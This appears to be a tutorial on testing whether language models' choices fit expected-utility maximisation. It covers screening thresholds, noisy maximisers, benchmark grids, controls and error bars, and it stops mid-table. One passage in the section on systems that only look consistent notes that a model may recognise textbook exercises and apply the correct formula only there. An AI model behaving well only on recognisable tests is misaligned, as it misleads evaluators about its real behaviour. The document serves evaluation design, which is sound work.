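# Testing whether a system's choices fit expected-utility maximisation: responses to probabilities, costs and near-ties

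## What expected-utility maximisation predicts about choices

Expected utility theory is the standard account, in economics and in philosophy, of how to choose when the results of a choice are uncertain. It needs two ingredients. A utility is a number for how much the agent values an outcome, and a probability is a number for how likely that outcome is. To get the expected utility of an action, the agent multiplies the utility of each possible outcome by its probability and adds up the products:

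$$EU(a) = \sum_{s} p(s)\,u(a,s)$$

Here $a$ is an action, $s$ is a possible state of the world, and $u(a,s)$ is the utility of taking $a$ in state $s$. An expected-utility maximiser takes the action with the highest expected utility.

Thoma's *Decision Theory*, a survey chapter for philosophers, separates three uses of the theory: advising somebody who has to decide, judging decisions, and predicting or interpreting what somebody else does. Testing a system from its choices belongs to the third use, because the tester wants to know whether the recorded choices look like those of a maximiser. Most of the recent tests concern large language models, programs that have learned from text to answer written prompts, but the same arithmetic applies to the choices of a doctor or a bank.

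### A screening decision

*Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models* (Smolin and Wilder, 2026) gave nine language models a set of tasks that included screening patients for chronic kidney disease. For each patient, a system either acts, by ordering a test, or holds back. Acting on a healthy patient is a false positive, which wastes a test and time. Holding back on a sick patient is a false negative, which leaves the disease undetected. Suppose a false positive costs 1 and a false negative costs $r$, so $r$ is the cost ratio. Correct decisions cost nothing. Cost is negative utility, so the option with the highest expected utility is the one with the lowest expected cost.

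Write $p$ for the probability that the patient is sick. Acting goes wrong only with a healthy patient, so its expected cost is $1-p$. Holding back goes wrong only with a sick one, so its expected cost is $pr$. Acting is cheaper when $pr > 1-p$, which rearranges to $p > 1/(r+1)$. With any two error costs $c_{FP}$ and $c_{FN}$ in place of 1 and $r$, the same steps give the decision threshold, the probability above which acting has the lower expected cost:

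$$p^* = \frac{c_{FP}}{c_{FP}+c_{FN}}$$

For a patient with $p = 0.15$, if a false negative costs 4, the expected cost is 0.60 for holding back and 0.85 for acting, so the right choice is to hold back. If a false negative costs 9, the expected cost of holding back rises to 1.35 while that of acting stays at 0.85, so the right choice is to act. The right choice switches where $0.15r = 0.85$, at $r = 5.67$. The table shows the same calculation for the four cost ratios that Smolin and Wilder used and for the switching point.

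| Cost ratio $r$ | Decision threshold | Expected cost of holding back | Expected cost of acting | Difference | Cheaper option |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.30 | 0.85 | −0.55 | hold back |
| 4 | 0.20 | 0.60 | 0.85 | −0.25 | hold back |
| 5.67 | 0.15 | 0.85 | 0.85 | 0 | tie |
| 9 | 0.10 | 1.35 | 0.85 | +0.50 | act |
| 19 | 0.05 | 2.85 | 0.85 | +2.00 | act |

It can be right to act on a disease that the patient probably does not have. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) gives a more familiar example, in which a bank can be right to refuse a large credit-card transaction that is probably legitimate, because the bank bears the loss if it is fraudulent.

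Two physicians, Stephen Pauker and Jerome Kassirer, stated this rule for medical treatment in 1975. They compared the net benefit $B$ of treating a sick patient with the net harm $H$ of treating a healthy one and derived a treatment threshold of $1/(1+B/H)$, which is $1/(1+r)$ with $r = B/H$. Their sequel, *The threshold approach to clinical decision making* (1980), adds the option of testing before deciding on treatment, which creates a second threshold. The physician should withhold treatment below the lower threshold, test between the two, and treat without testing above the upper one. A single threshold therefore holds only when the system has exactly two options. If a prompt allows the system to ask for more information, asking at intermediate probabilities may be what the theory requires.

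Elkan worked on the same problem for classifiers, programs that sort cases into classes. Standard learning methods are designed to maximise accuracy, which amounts to using a threshold of 0.5 whatever the errors cost. He recommended training the classifier on the unaltered data, then computing the best decision from its probability estimates and the costs. He also showed that multiplying every entry in the cost table by the same positive number, or adding the same amount to every entry, leaves the best choices unchanged. If correct decisions have costs of their own, $c_{FP}$ becomes the extra cost of acting over holding back on a healthy patient, and $c_{FN}$ the extra cost of holding back over acting on a sick one. The four costs in the table then affect the decision only through the ratio of $c_{FP}$ to $c_{FN}$.

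That is convenient for a tester, but the costs in the formula are the system's own utilities. If a prompt gives the costs in dollars, their ratio may differ from the one that governs the choice, because a system may care less about the thousandth dollar than about the first.

### Three things to check

The formula yields three predictions, and a tester can check each by changing the numbers in the problem.

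- Hold the cost ratio fixed and make the disease more probable, and the system should act more. At $r = 4$ it should hold back at a probability of 0.15 and act at 0.25.
- Hold the probability fixed and make a missed case more costly, and the system should again act more. At a probability of 0.15 the change should come between $r = 4$ and $r = 9$.
- Near the threshold, choices should follow the expected-cost gap, which is the expected cost of holding back minus the expected cost of acting. In the screening problem it equals $pr-(1-p)$, or $p(r+1)-1$.

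The prediction about the gap is the most demanding of these because it involves probability and cost together. A patient with $p = 0.15$ and $r = 9$ and a patient with $p = 0.30$ and $r = 4$ both give a gap of 0.50. If the system weighs costs by probabilities, it should treat the two patients alike, even though one prompt contains a higher probability and the other a higher cost. A system that becomes more cautious whenever any number in the prompt goes up could respond in the right direction to both probability and cost and still fail this test.

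### Strict and noisy maximisers

The meaning of "follow the gap" depends on the kind of maximiser. A strict maximiser always takes the option with the highest expected utility, however small its lead. With $r = 5$ and $p = 0.17$, the expected cost is 0.85 for holding back and 0.83 for acting, so a strict maximiser acts every time. At $p = 0.16$ the expected costs are 0.80 and 0.84, so it never acts. The theory leaves the choice open only at an exact tie, here at $p = 1/6$, where, as Elkan notes, either option is optimal.

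A noisy maximiser takes the better option more often the larger its lead, but sometimes takes the worse one. The usual formula for this is the logit model. With $g$ for the expected-cost gap,

$$\Pr(\text{act}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-\lambda g}}$$

where $\lambda$ is the sensitivity, a number that one can estimate from repeated runs. At a sensitivity of 4, the system acts 52% of the time when the gap is 0.02, 88% when it is 0.50, and practically always when it is 2.00. At a gap of −0.25 it acts 27% of the time, although holding back is the better option.

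Graded choice near a tie is thus a prediction about noisy maximisers only. Wavering between nearly equal options is evidence against a strict maximiser, but a system that doesn't waver may still register how close the options are. However, a strict maximiser can also produce graded choices if its probability estimate varies. A language model that reasons before it answers may estimate 0.14 on one run and 0.19 on the next. If it applies the threshold of 1/6 each time, it will choose differently on the two runs, and its choices will look graded when totalled over many runs.

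*When Agents Say One Thing and Do Another* (Yamin, Tang and colleagues, 2026) defines a wider class of noisy maximisers. An agent in this class chooses the probability of each action to maximise its average expected utility minus a penalty. If the penalty is the negative entropy of those probabilities, which is higher when choices are more predictable, the result is the logit model. The class also includes agents that maximise utility plus a random shock, and agents that trade off expected utility against deviation from a default policy. Yamin and colleagues note that many post-training methods for language models have this last form.

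An agent with a default policy may not split its choices evenly at a tie. When the options have equal expected utility, it follows its default, which might be to act 70% of the time. Predicting an even split therefore requires an extra assumption. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* (2026) explicitly assumes that an indifferent model should give each label half the choice probability, provided that it has no bias towards the option that comes first.

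In practice, strict and noisy maximisation differ by degree. Smolin and Wilder inferred a model's degree of belief in each case, then plotted how often models acted at each level of belief. In less capable models, the rate of action rose weakly and noisily with belief. In stronger models, the pattern came progressively closer to a sharp threshold.

### What "as if" means

According to Thoma, the theory requires an agent either to maximise expected utility or to act as if it did. The "as if" version comes from a family of mathematical results called representation theorems. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) sets out the two best-known ones.

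John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern published their expected-utility theorem in 1944. It has four axioms about preferences between lotteries, which are options with known probabilities for each prize. Completeness requires that the agent can compare any two lotteries. Transitivity requires that if B is at least as good as A, and C is at least as good as B, then C is at least as good as A. Continuity requires that if B ranks between A and C, some gamble that yields either A or C is exactly as good as B. Independence requires that if B is at least as good as A, then a gamble that yields B or a third lottery C is at least as good as one that yields A or C with the same probabilities. An agent's preferences obey all four axioms if and only if there is a utility function such that the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility.

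In 1954, Leonard Savage dropped the assumption that the probabilities are known. His axioms apply to preferences between acts whose results depend on an uncertain state of the world, and he derived both a utility function and a unique probability function from those preferences alone. A test prompt that gives the patient's chance of disease as 15% fits von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem, while one that gives the patient's age, blood pressure and laboratory results fits Savage's, because the system has to supply the probability itself.

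Both theorems leave the zero point and unit of utility arbitrary, as with temperature scales. Thoma explains that all the admissible utility functions share the same ratios between utility differences. The cost ratio is one of these ratios, namely how much worse holding back is than acting when the patient is sick, divided by how much worse acting is than holding back when the patient is healthy. So choices can in principle reveal the cost ratio, but not the utility of a missed diagnosis by itself.

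Both theorems show how an observer can describe a pattern of preferences, whatever process produces the choices. Suppose a clinic orders the kidney test for every diabetic over sixty and for nobody else. If those happen to be the patients whose probability of disease exceeds 0.10, the clinic's choices match those of a strict maximiser with a cost ratio of 9, even though nobody there has estimated a probability or calculated an expected cost. Conversely, a language model may write out a correct expected-cost calculation and then choose the option with the higher expected cost, in which case it is not maximising.

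The theorems also require preferences over far more options than a test can cover. Savage assumed preferences over every possible assignment of outcomes to states, including acts nobody could perform, such as one that leads to the same miserable wet walk whether or not it rains. A finite set of screening problems can show that a system's choices conflict with expected utility. If it finds no conflict, the tester knows that those choices fit, but needs a further argument that the system's other choices would fit too. A language model's construction doesn't guarantee that it obeys the axioms either. *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* treats the axioms as restrictions to evaluate, and each can be tested separately.

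### The triviality objection

Any system's choices can be described as if they maximise expected utility, provided that utility may depend on every detail of the case. Suppose a system orders tests only for patients whose surnames begin with A to M. If its utility function assigns 1 to testing these patients and to not testing the others, and 0 to any other choice, the system maximises expected utility in every case, even if it has no beliefs about the patients' kidneys. Yamin and colleagues give the general construction, in which utility is 1 when the action is whatever the agent in fact does with the details $x$ of the case, and 0 otherwise.

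Philosophers discuss the same problem as a question of how finely to divide outcomes. An agent that prefers b to a, c to b, and a to c has cyclic preferences, which violate transitivity. But the cycle disappears if the a it compares with b and the a it compares with c are treated as different outcomes, a₁ and a₂. Thoma describes three rules for preventing this. John Broome would let two outcomes count as different only if it is not irrational to prefer one to the other. Philip Pettit would require them to differ in some quality the agent cares about. James Dreier would require the agent to strictly prefer one of them in some circumstances. Dreier's rule may allow finer distinctions than the other two, and the finer the distinctions, the less the axioms rule out.

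A simpler remedy is for the tester to fix what utility may depend on before looking at the choices. Yamin and colleagues let it depend only on the action and the true state. In the screening problem, that leaves four utilities, which reduce to one cost ratio. The alphabetical system now fails because it treats two patients with the same probability of disease differently based on their surnames. Echenique (2019), in *New Developments in Revealed Preference Theory*, gives the general principle: first choose a class of utility functions, and the empirical content of the theory is then the set of possible datasets that some function in the class can explain. If that set contains every possible dataset, the choices cannot test the theory. The argument also appears in debates about AI, where one commenter on the online essay *coherent decisions imply consistent utilities* called it "wildly misleading"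 to claim that all behaviour can count as expected-utility maximisation, arguing that the claim relies on a trivial notion of outcomes.

Restricting utility is not enough. If the tester may also assign the system any belief about each patient, she can again make the alphabetical system fit expected-utility maximisation by supposing it believes that the Andersons are probably sick and the Youngs probably well. She therefore has to constrain the beliefs too. She can state the probability in the prompt, or ask the system for its probability in a separate conversation and use that answer, the elicited probability, as a measurement. She can also present the same patient at several cost ratios, so that one belief has to account for all the choices. Smolin and Wilder faced a similar problem in their statistics. A single number per case can encode arbitrary behaviour if the rule that turns the number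 into choices is flexible enough, so they allowed only rules under which a higher degree of belief makes acting more likely.

A drawback of this remedy is that the tester may leave something off the list that the system has good reason to care about, such as a patient's request not to have any tests. The system's choices would then fail the test, and the failure would be evidence against the combination of expected-utility maximisation and that list. The tester would need to try altered problems to tell which of the two is at fault.

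### Whether good prediction is enough for beliefs and goals

If a system passes the test, does it believe that the patient has a 15% chance of disease and want to avoid missing cases?

Interpretationism holds that a system has certain beliefs and desires exactly when the hypothesis that it is rational and has them predicts its actions well enough. Smolin and Wilder quote this formulation from Simon Goldstein and Harvey Lederman. The idea is much older than language models. In 1926, Frank Ramsey used expected utility to infer a person's degrees of belief from their behaviour. Donald Davidson later argued that one can only infer attitudes from actions by assuming that the agent is to some extent rational.

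Smolin and Wilder provide the kind of evidence this school asks for. They asked each model sixteen questions about each of 500 cases in three domains: kidney screening, the party game Werewolf, and forecasts of social-science experiments. Some questions asked for a probability and others for a decision. The researchers inferred a single number for each case, a degree of belief, from some of the answers and used it to predict the others. For the most capable models, the predictions ranked pairs of cases correctly about 80 to 95% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Much of this accuracy remained when the researchers predicted decisions in a domain, or under a wording of the costs, that they had left out of the fitting. They conclude that "belief" is a useful abstraction for such models, but grant that a sceptic could accept all these results and still deny that the models believe anything.

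A sceptic could object that the expected-utility description is never the only one available. Thoma points out that the representation theorems show only that one *can* represent the agent as a maximiser. Other representations may also be possible, and it is unclear why the expected-utility version should be the one that identifies the agent's real beliefs. In the screening problem, for example, a system with accurate probabilities and a cost ratio of 9 switches at a probability of 0.10, and so does a system with a cost ratio of 4 that inflates the odds of disease by a factor of 2.25. The two systems make identical choices between acting and holding back, although their beliefs and goals differ. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* accepts that the probabilities and utilities from Savage's theorem need not be the agent's own, but holds that inference to the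 best explanation favours reading them that way. Eliciting a probability from each system can help to tell the two apart, but a thorough sceptic would treat the answer as one more piece of text. Yamin and colleagues themselves start from the worry that a stated probability may have no connection with anything else the model does.

Another reason is that, according to the Stanford Encyclopedia, most philosophers and decision theorists take a preference to be a judgment that explains choices and is distinct from them. On that view, the clinic that refers diabetics over sixty by rule has no belief about any patient's kidney risk, however well "believes that the risk exceeds 10%" predicts its referrals. An interpretationist can reasonably reply that attributing a belief is justified only if it predicts well across a broad range of situations. If the cost of a false positive doubled, the clinic's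 referrals would not change, so the attributed belief would no longer predict them.

Utilities that predict one kind of choice may not predict others, so the range of choices tested matters. *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) fitted utilities to seven language models' choices between pairs of outcomes and predicted held-out choices with a mean accuracy of 0.944. But the preferences did not become incentives, which the paper's subtitle calls a "utility-behavior gap". An interpretationist can take this to mean that the models lacked the goals in question, because their full range of behaviour did not fit those goals. A sceptic can take it as a warning about every inference from choices to goals. Those whom Thoma calls constructivists regard utility as only a convenient summary of preferences, so for them there is no further fact about the system's real utilities for the interpretationist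 and the sceptic to disagree about.

Anyone who attributes beliefs to a system still has to decide whether they belong to the model or to a single run. Smolin and Wilder had two models, Gemma 3 12B and DeepSeek V3.2, reason about the same case several times, and asked for a probability repeatedly after each stretch of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers was associated with which stretch of reasoning preceded them. Answers given after the same reasoning as a decision also generally predicted it better than answers given after different reasoning. For these two models, at least, the belief that best predicts a choice belongs partly to the individual run, so a tester who elicits a probability in one conversation and a decision in another is measuring two slightly different things.

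## Building the set of choice problems

A single choice is little evidence of whether a system maximises expected utility. If it orders the kidney test for one patient, it may have a high cost ratio or a high estimate of the risk, or it may order the test for everybody. The tester needs a set of problems that differ in known ways, so that the theory predicts which choices will change. In order, she fixes the evidence, actions and outcomes; chooses the quantity to vary and sets its levels; writes, randomises and repeats the versions; and fixes the pass criteria before collecting any answers.

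### What stays the same

The versions of a problem should match word for word except for the quantity under test. In *Training Language Models to Be Coherent Decision-Makers*, Yamin, Fernandes and colleagues (2026) built 16,000 prompts by crossing 200 cases with five pairs of costs, eight framings and two runs. They worded the evidence and the event identically in every version of a case, so neither can explain a change in the choice.

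A choice problem can be ambiguous if it doesn't state what correct decisions cost. For example, if a prompt sets the cost of a test at 1 and the cost of a missed disease at 9, and correct decisions cost nothing, the system should test when the probability of disease is above 0.10. But a real test costs money whether or not the patient is sick. If the system counts that cost in both cases, missing the disease costs only 8 more than finding it, and the threshold rises to 1/9, or about 0.111. For a patient with a probability of 0.11, testing is then the right choice under the first interpretation but not the second. Adding a sentence to the prompt stating that correct decisions cost nothing removes the ambiguity.

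### A grid for the screening problem

The grid below crosses seven probabilities with four cost ratios. Each cell gives the better option and the expected-cost gap, $p(r+1)-1$. A cell counts as a near-tie if its gap is within 0.20 of zero.

| Probability | $r=1$ (threshold 0.50) | $r=4$ (0.20) | $r=9$ (0.10) | $r=19$ (0.05) | Flip as $r$ rises |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | hold, −0.96 | hold, −0.90 | hold, −0.80 | hold, −0.60 | none |
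| 0.06 | hold, −0.88 | hold, −0.70 | hold, −0.40 | act, +0.20 (near-tie) | between 9 and 19 |
| 0.11 | hold, −0.78 | hold, −0.45 | act, +0.10 (near-tie) | act, +1.20 | between 4 and 9 |
| 0.19 | hold, −0.62 | hold, −0.05 (near-tie) | act, +0.90 | act, +2.80 | between 4 and 9 |
| 0.30 | hold, −0.40 | act, +0.50 | act, +2.00 | act, +5.00 | between 1 and 4 |
| 0.48 | hold, −0.04 (near-tie) | act, +1.40 | act, +3.80 | act, +8.60 | between 1 and 4 |
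| 0.70 | act, +0.40 | act, +2.50 | act, +6.00 | act, +13.00 | none |
| **Flip as probability rises** | between 0.48 and 0.70 | between 0.19 and 0.30 | between 0.06 and 0.11 | between 0.02 and 0.06 | |

No cell is an exact tie, but the near-ties are poor places to look for a change in choice. A noisy maximiser with a sensitivity of 4 acts in 46% of runs at a gap of −0.04 and in 69% at a gap of +0.20, so a tester could easily mistake its behaviour there for a failure to respond. The rows for 0.11, 0.19 and 0.30 each have a cell where holding back is clearly better and one where acting is clearly better, so the test of the cost ratio relies on them. For the test of probability, every column has a clear cell on each side of its threshold.

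The set includes the rows for 0.02 and 0.70 because the choice should not flip in them. At a probability of 0.02, holding back is better even when a missed case costs 19 times as much as a needless test. A system that becomes more cautious whenever a number in the prompt goes up may fail here. A small increase in how often the system acts is acceptable, since the noisy maximiser with a sensitivity of 4 goes from acting 2% of the time to 8% in this row.

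The score for the grid has to be based on flips in the system's choices, because a count of correct cells can hide a failure to respond to costs. A system that ignores costs and acts whenever the probability exceeds 0.15 is correct in 21 of the 24 cells that are not near-ties, or 88%, even though its choice never flips when the cost ratio changes.

### Levels for rare and severe outcomes

Evenly spaced probabilities work badly when the outcome is rare and severe. If a missed case is 300 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold is about 0.003, and levels of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3 all lie far above it.

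The rule for acting, $pr > 1-p$, shows how to space the levels. Dividing both sides by $1-p$ gives

$$\frac{p}{1-p}\times r > 1$$

The fraction on the left is the odds of the outcome, which for a rare outcome is almost the same as its probability. What matters is the product of the odds and the cost ratio, so making the outcome ten times as likely has nearly the same effect on the right choice as making a miss ten times as costly. Levels should therefore go up by a constant factor. This is the grid with steps of ten:

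| Chance of the outcome | $r=30$ | $r=300$ | $r=3{,}000$ |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 10,000 | hold, −1.00 | hold, −0.97 | hold, −0.70 |
| 1 in 1,000 | hold, −0.97 | hold, −0.70 | act, +2.00 |
| 1 in 100 | hold, −0.69 | act, +2.01 | act, +29.01 |
| 1 in 10 | act, +2.10 | act, +29.10 | act, +299.10 |

Problems far from the threshold cannot show a response. At $r=3{,}000$, a rise from 1 in 100 to 1 in 10 should not change the choice, because acting was already much the better option. At $r=30$, a rise from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 1,000 should not change it either. A noisy maximiser with a sensitivity of 4 would go from acting in 1.8% of runs to 2.0% there, and a tester would need tens of thousands of runs to detect that. If she used only these problems, she might report that the system ignores a tenfold increase in a severe risk, even though it chose correctly each time.

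For outcomes this rare, the prompt should state the probability. When Yamin and colleagues asked small models for just a probability, the models used a limited set of widely spaced values, and about half of all repeated pairs were identical. Such answers are unlikely to distinguish 1 in 1,000 from 1 in 3,000.

### Wording the probability and the costs

In the screening grid, too, the tester has to decide whether to state the probability or let the evidence imply it. Stating it lets her set each patient's probability to exactly the level the grid requires. Otherwise she has to elicit the system's own estimates and accept whatever levels she gets.

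Stating the probability changes the task. In *Can Revealed Preferences Clarify LLM Alignment and Steering?*, Yamin, Tang and colleagues (2026) gave language models medical cases in which they could diagnose an illness, rule it out or defer. The researchers fitted the costs that best explained each model's choices, then counted how many choices were the best ones under those costs. For GPT-5 with high reasoning effort, 74.6% were best when the prompt contained only the clinical evidence, and 100% were best when the prompt also gave the probability the model had reported in another conversation. The fitted cost ratios also shifted. So a system that chooses well with stated probabilities may do worse when it has to form its own. A reasonable design would use stated probabilities for the main grid and a smaller set of evidence-only cases to check whether the pattern holds.

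Costs raise a similar problem. "A missed case is far worse than an unnecessary test" doesn't set a probability threshold for testing, so either choice at a probability of 0.15 is compatible with it. Such wording supports only a weak test of whether the system acts at least as often when a miss is "far worse" as when it is "slightly worse". Dollar amounts set a ratio, but the system may not value money in proportion to the amount. A compromise is to state the ratio in an ordinary sentence, as Yamin, Kelly and colleagues (2026) did in *High-Stakes Decisions with Language Models*. They studied emergency triage, where the choice is whether to send a patient to the emergency department. They told models that failing to send a patient who needed emergency care was a certain number of times more, or less, serious than sending one who did not, using seven ratios from 1:100 to 100:1. Prompts that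 instead gave the equivalent probability threshold produced similar results.

Once the prompts exist, the tester should recompute the threshold from the numbers in each one, as Yamin and colleagues did for their benchmark, because rounding can move a near-tie to the other side of the threshold. If a writer turns costs of $130 and $520 into "about $100" and "about $500", the cost ratio rises from 4 to 5 and the threshold falls from 0.20 to 0.167. For a patient with a probability of 0.19, the right choice then changes from holding back to acting.

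### What to ask for in the answer

When a test uses elicited probabilities, the experimenter can ask for the probability and the decision together or in separate conversations. Yamin and colleagues separate the two because, in experiments with people, stating a belief can change the action that follows. Mentioning costs may also shift the stated probability, so in the triage study they asked for the probability without mentioning costs or actions.

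When the probability and the decision come from separate conversations, the system may reason differently about the same patient in each. Asking several times and averaging reduces this noise, though it may not matter much for some purposes. In the study with the option to defer, Yamin and colleagues found that replacing one answer with the average of five changed the fitted cost ratios by less than 2%. A tester can also ask for the probability both ways. The 16,000-prompt benchmark has one probability from a separate conversation and another given alongside the decision, so researchers can see whether the belief changed and whether the action fits the probability given with it. But asking for a probability hints at how to decide, so the main choice shares should come from prompts that ask only for the decision.

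Written reasoning makes a large difference, at least in small models. Yamin and colleagues tested six of them and found that when the models answered without written reasoning, between a quarter and a half of their decisions contradicted the probability in the same answer. When the prompt asked for reasoning first, the share fell to between 5% and 8% for three of the six. But that prompt also told the model to work out the expected value of each option and pick the better one, so it tested whether the model could carry out the procedure. A tester who wants to know whether a system chooses this way without being told to should ask it to reason without naming a method.

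The design should include short answers and written reasoning as separate conditions. Some models reason in hidden text before they reply, so the tester also has to make sure that no hidden reasoning precedes the short answers. The same researchers switched off hidden reasoning in the models that had such a mode, and made their program stop if a prompt left it on.

### Controls

Systems may favour whichever option comes first or is labelled A. In Smolin and Wilder's screening prompts, the option to screen always comes first and is always labelled A, so a preference for that position or label would look like a preference for screening. Testers can avoid this by varying position and label separately, which gives four arrangements of the same two options. They should check the results for each arrangement before averaging, because a system that always picks the first option would choose screening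 in 100% of runs when it comes first and 0% when it comes second. This averages to 50% in every cell, which looks like indifference.

A placebo is a change to the problem that should not affect the system's choices. It should match the real change in length and preferably in its numbers. If the real change raises the cost ratio from 4 to 19, the placebo might raise the number of examination rooms in the clinic from 4 to 19. If the placebo increases acting as much as the real change does, the system is responding to the larger number rather than the cost. Yamin and colleagues put length-matched sentences in place of a cost to test whether models detected that it was missing. One of these sentences gave the time an intervention takes, about 45 minutes, which would make it a poor placebo in the screening problem because a system could reasonably count time as a cost of acting.

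Most of the order swaps and placebos should go in the near-tie cells, because far from the threshold one option is so much better that a modest bias won't change the choice.

The tester also needs problems in which one option is plainly better. In one, the test is free and harmless and a missed disease is fatal. In another, the test is dangerous and the disease harmless. If a system gets these wrong, it is probably ignoring the costs in the prompt, and its choices in the grid are hard to interpret. The tester needs both problems because a system that always chooses the test would pass the first.

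### Randomising and repeating

Each problem should start a new conversation, so that earlier answers cannot influence later ones. The tester should also send the problems in random order. If she ran all the problems at $r=4$ on Monday and all those at $r=19$ on Friday, an update to the model in between would look like a response to cost.

Repeated runs should be independent draws at the system's normal settings. With some software, the same prompt and random seed produce identical text, so a hundred runs provide no more information than one. Lowering the temperature, the setting that controls how random a model's answers are, makes results more consistent, but Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against it unless the lower temperature is itself being studied. It would be especially harmful in this test because a system that acts in 55% of runs at its normal temperature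 may act in all of them at zero, making a noisy maximiser look like a strict one.

If a system acts in a share $q$ of $n$ independent runs of one problem, the standard error of that share is

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{q(1-q)}{n}}$$

A share of 0.5 over 100 runs has a standard error of 0.05 and a 95% interval from about 0.40 to 0.60. The difference between two such shares has a standard error of 0.07. The tester needs about 390 runs of each problem for an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of 0.10 at the 5% significance level, and about 44 runs of each for a difference of 0.30.

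The formula is unreliable when the share is near 0 or 1, where a good maximiser's choices should mostly be. If the system acts in 20 runs out of 20, the formula gives a standard error of zero. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (2025) warns against error bars of this type with fewer than a few hundred datapoints. The Wilson interval gives a lower limit of 0.84 for 20 out of 20. It is one of the methods in the software library that Chandrahas (2026) describes in *evalci*.

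### Why more runs are not more cases

A hundred runs on one patient show how the system treats that patient. To learn how it treats patients in general, the tester needs more patients, even if every prompt states the same probability, because the descriptions may affect the choice. Miller splits the variance of an average score into two parts. In terms of choice shares, with $n$ cases and $K$ runs of each,

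$$\mathrm{Var} = \frac{1}{n}\left(V + \frac{S}{K}\right)$$

where $V$ is the variance of the true choice share from case to case and $S$ is the average variance between runs of one case. Extra runs shrink only the part that contains $S$. In Miller's worked example the true shares are spread evenly between 0 and 1, which makes $V = 1/12$ and $S = 1/6$. With these values, a budget of 1,000 answers gives very different precision depending on how the tester spends it:

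| Cases | Runs per case | Standard error |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | 100 | 0.092 |
| 100 | 10 | 0.032 |
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.016 |

Treating all 1,000 answers as independent would give 0.016 in every row, but the correct figure in the first row is almost six times as large. If the descriptions made no difference, $V$ would be zero and extra runs would be as useful as extra cases, but the tester can't know that in advance. She still needs some repetition to measure the choice share of an individual problem, particularly a near-tie.

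The tester can get reliable error bars with a clustered bootstrap, a simple method that resamples whole cases. She draws cases at random with replacement until she has as many as she started with, keeping all the answers for each case together across every run, cost ratio and option order. She then recalculates the result. After repeating the draw and calculation a few thousand times, she takes the middle 95% of the results as the interval. Because each resample compares cost ratios within the same patients, differences between patients largely cancel out.

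It is not always obvious what counts as a case. The triage study used vignettes written by clinicians, each in versions that varied the patient's race and sex, the presence of a misleading cue, and barriers to care, for 16 possible combinations. If every vignette appeared in all 16, the 64 emergencies in the main analysis came from only four vignettes. Yamin and colleagues resampled by case to calculate their intervals, which will be too narrow if they counted each version, rather than each vignette, as a case.

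### Systems that only look consistent

In the screening grid, a system that always acts is easy to detect because it gets only 13 of the 24 clear cells right. Detection is harder if the tester first fits the costs to the system's choices. In the study with the option to defer, some models almost always deferred when the prompt gave no probability. A fitted deferral cost close to zero explains this, and a system that deferred every time would match its fitted costs in 100% of cases. Yamin and colleagues check whether a model's action contains information about the true outcome beyond its stated probability, but they point out that an agent that acts and reports at random would also pass. A system that always makes the same choice and one that chooses at random both fail if the tester requires the choice to flip.

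Requiring the choice to flip does not catch a system that recognises the exercise. Problems with a disease, a test and a false negative nine times as costly as a false positive are standard in decision analysis, and a language model's training text probably contains many worked solutions. The system may apply the formula perfectly to such a problem but ignore costs in one that doesn't look like a textbook exercise.

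Unusual ratios such as 7 or 13 help a little, as does setting the problem in a warehouse or a school. A better check is a problem that looks familiar but has an unusual answer. Suppose the test is an invasive biopsy and a false positive is nine times as bad as a false negative. The biopsy is then justified only if the probability of disease is above 0.90, so the right choice for a patient with a 70% chance of disease is not to order it. A system that has only learned that missing a disease is usually the worse mistake will order it anyway.

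### Pass criteria

With 28 cells and several controls, a tester who looks at the answers first can find a standard that almost any system meets. She can call an awkward cell a near-tie, or report only the rows that worked. The grid also contains 45 comparisons between neighbouring cells, so about two would look significant at the 5% level even if nothing affected the choices. Chandrahas recommends correcting for every comparison made, including those that nobody reports. It also helps to name a few main comparisons in advance. For this grid, the criteria might be:

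- On both problems with a plainly better option, the system chooses it in at least 95% of runs, in each option order.
- The share of acting rises by at least 0.30 from $r=4$ to $r=19$ at a probability of 0.11, from $r=1$ to $r=9$ at 0.19, and from $r=1$ to $r=4$ at 0.30, and each interval excludes zero after correction.
- The same holds in each column between a clear cell below the threshold and a clear cell above it.
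- At probabilities of 0.02 and 0.70, the share stays on the same side of one half at all four cost ratios.
- The whole 95% interval for the effect of the placebo lies between −0.10 and +0.10.

The choice of 0.30 determines how noisy a maximiser the tester will accept. At a probability of 0.30, a noisy maximiser with a sensitivity of 4 goes from acting in 17% of runs to acting in 88%, and passes easily. One with a sensitivity of 1 goes from 40% to 62% and fails, although it is still a noisy maximiser by definition.

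The placebo criterion requires the confidence interval to fit within the limits, because a small enough sample would guarantee a non-significant result. With 100 runs of each version and shares near 0.5, the interval extends about 0.14 on each side of the estimate, which is too wide. Increasing this to 400 runs of each version reduces the margin to about 0.07, so the interval can fit.

The tester also has to decide beforehand how to handle refusals and unreadable answers. Smolin and Wilder kept a case only if a program could read all sixteen of the model's answers. This rule kept every kidney case for some models, but only 63% of the Werewolf cases for Llama 3.1 70B. If a system refuses mostly when missing a case would have very bad consequences, dropping the refusals will distort the comparison the grid is designed for. Reporting refusals as a third kind of answer in each cell of the grid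 avoids this.

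## Testing the response to a more probable severe outcome

At a fixed cost ratio, a system that maximises expected utility should act at least as often when the disease is more probable. The tester checks this by raising the probability in steps and seeing whether the share of runs in which the system acts ever falls. If the share never falls as the probability rises, it is *monotonic* in the probability.

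The expected-cost gap, $p(r+1)-1$, grows with $p$ at any positive cost ratio $r$, so the tester doesn't need to know which ratio the system acts on. Strict and noisy maximisers should both pass the test.

### Reversals and sampling noise

The table gives results for three invented systems on the screening problem at $r=4$, where the threshold is 0.20. Each system answered 100 times at each probability. For comparison, the third column gives the shares expected from a noisy maximiser with a sensitivity of 4.

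| Probability | Expected-cost gap | Noisy maximiser | System A | System B | System C |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.02 | −0.90 | 3% | 4% | 100% | 41% |
| 0.06 | −0.70 | 6% | 9% | 100% | 38% |
| 0.11 | −0.45 | 14% | 6% | 100% | 44% |
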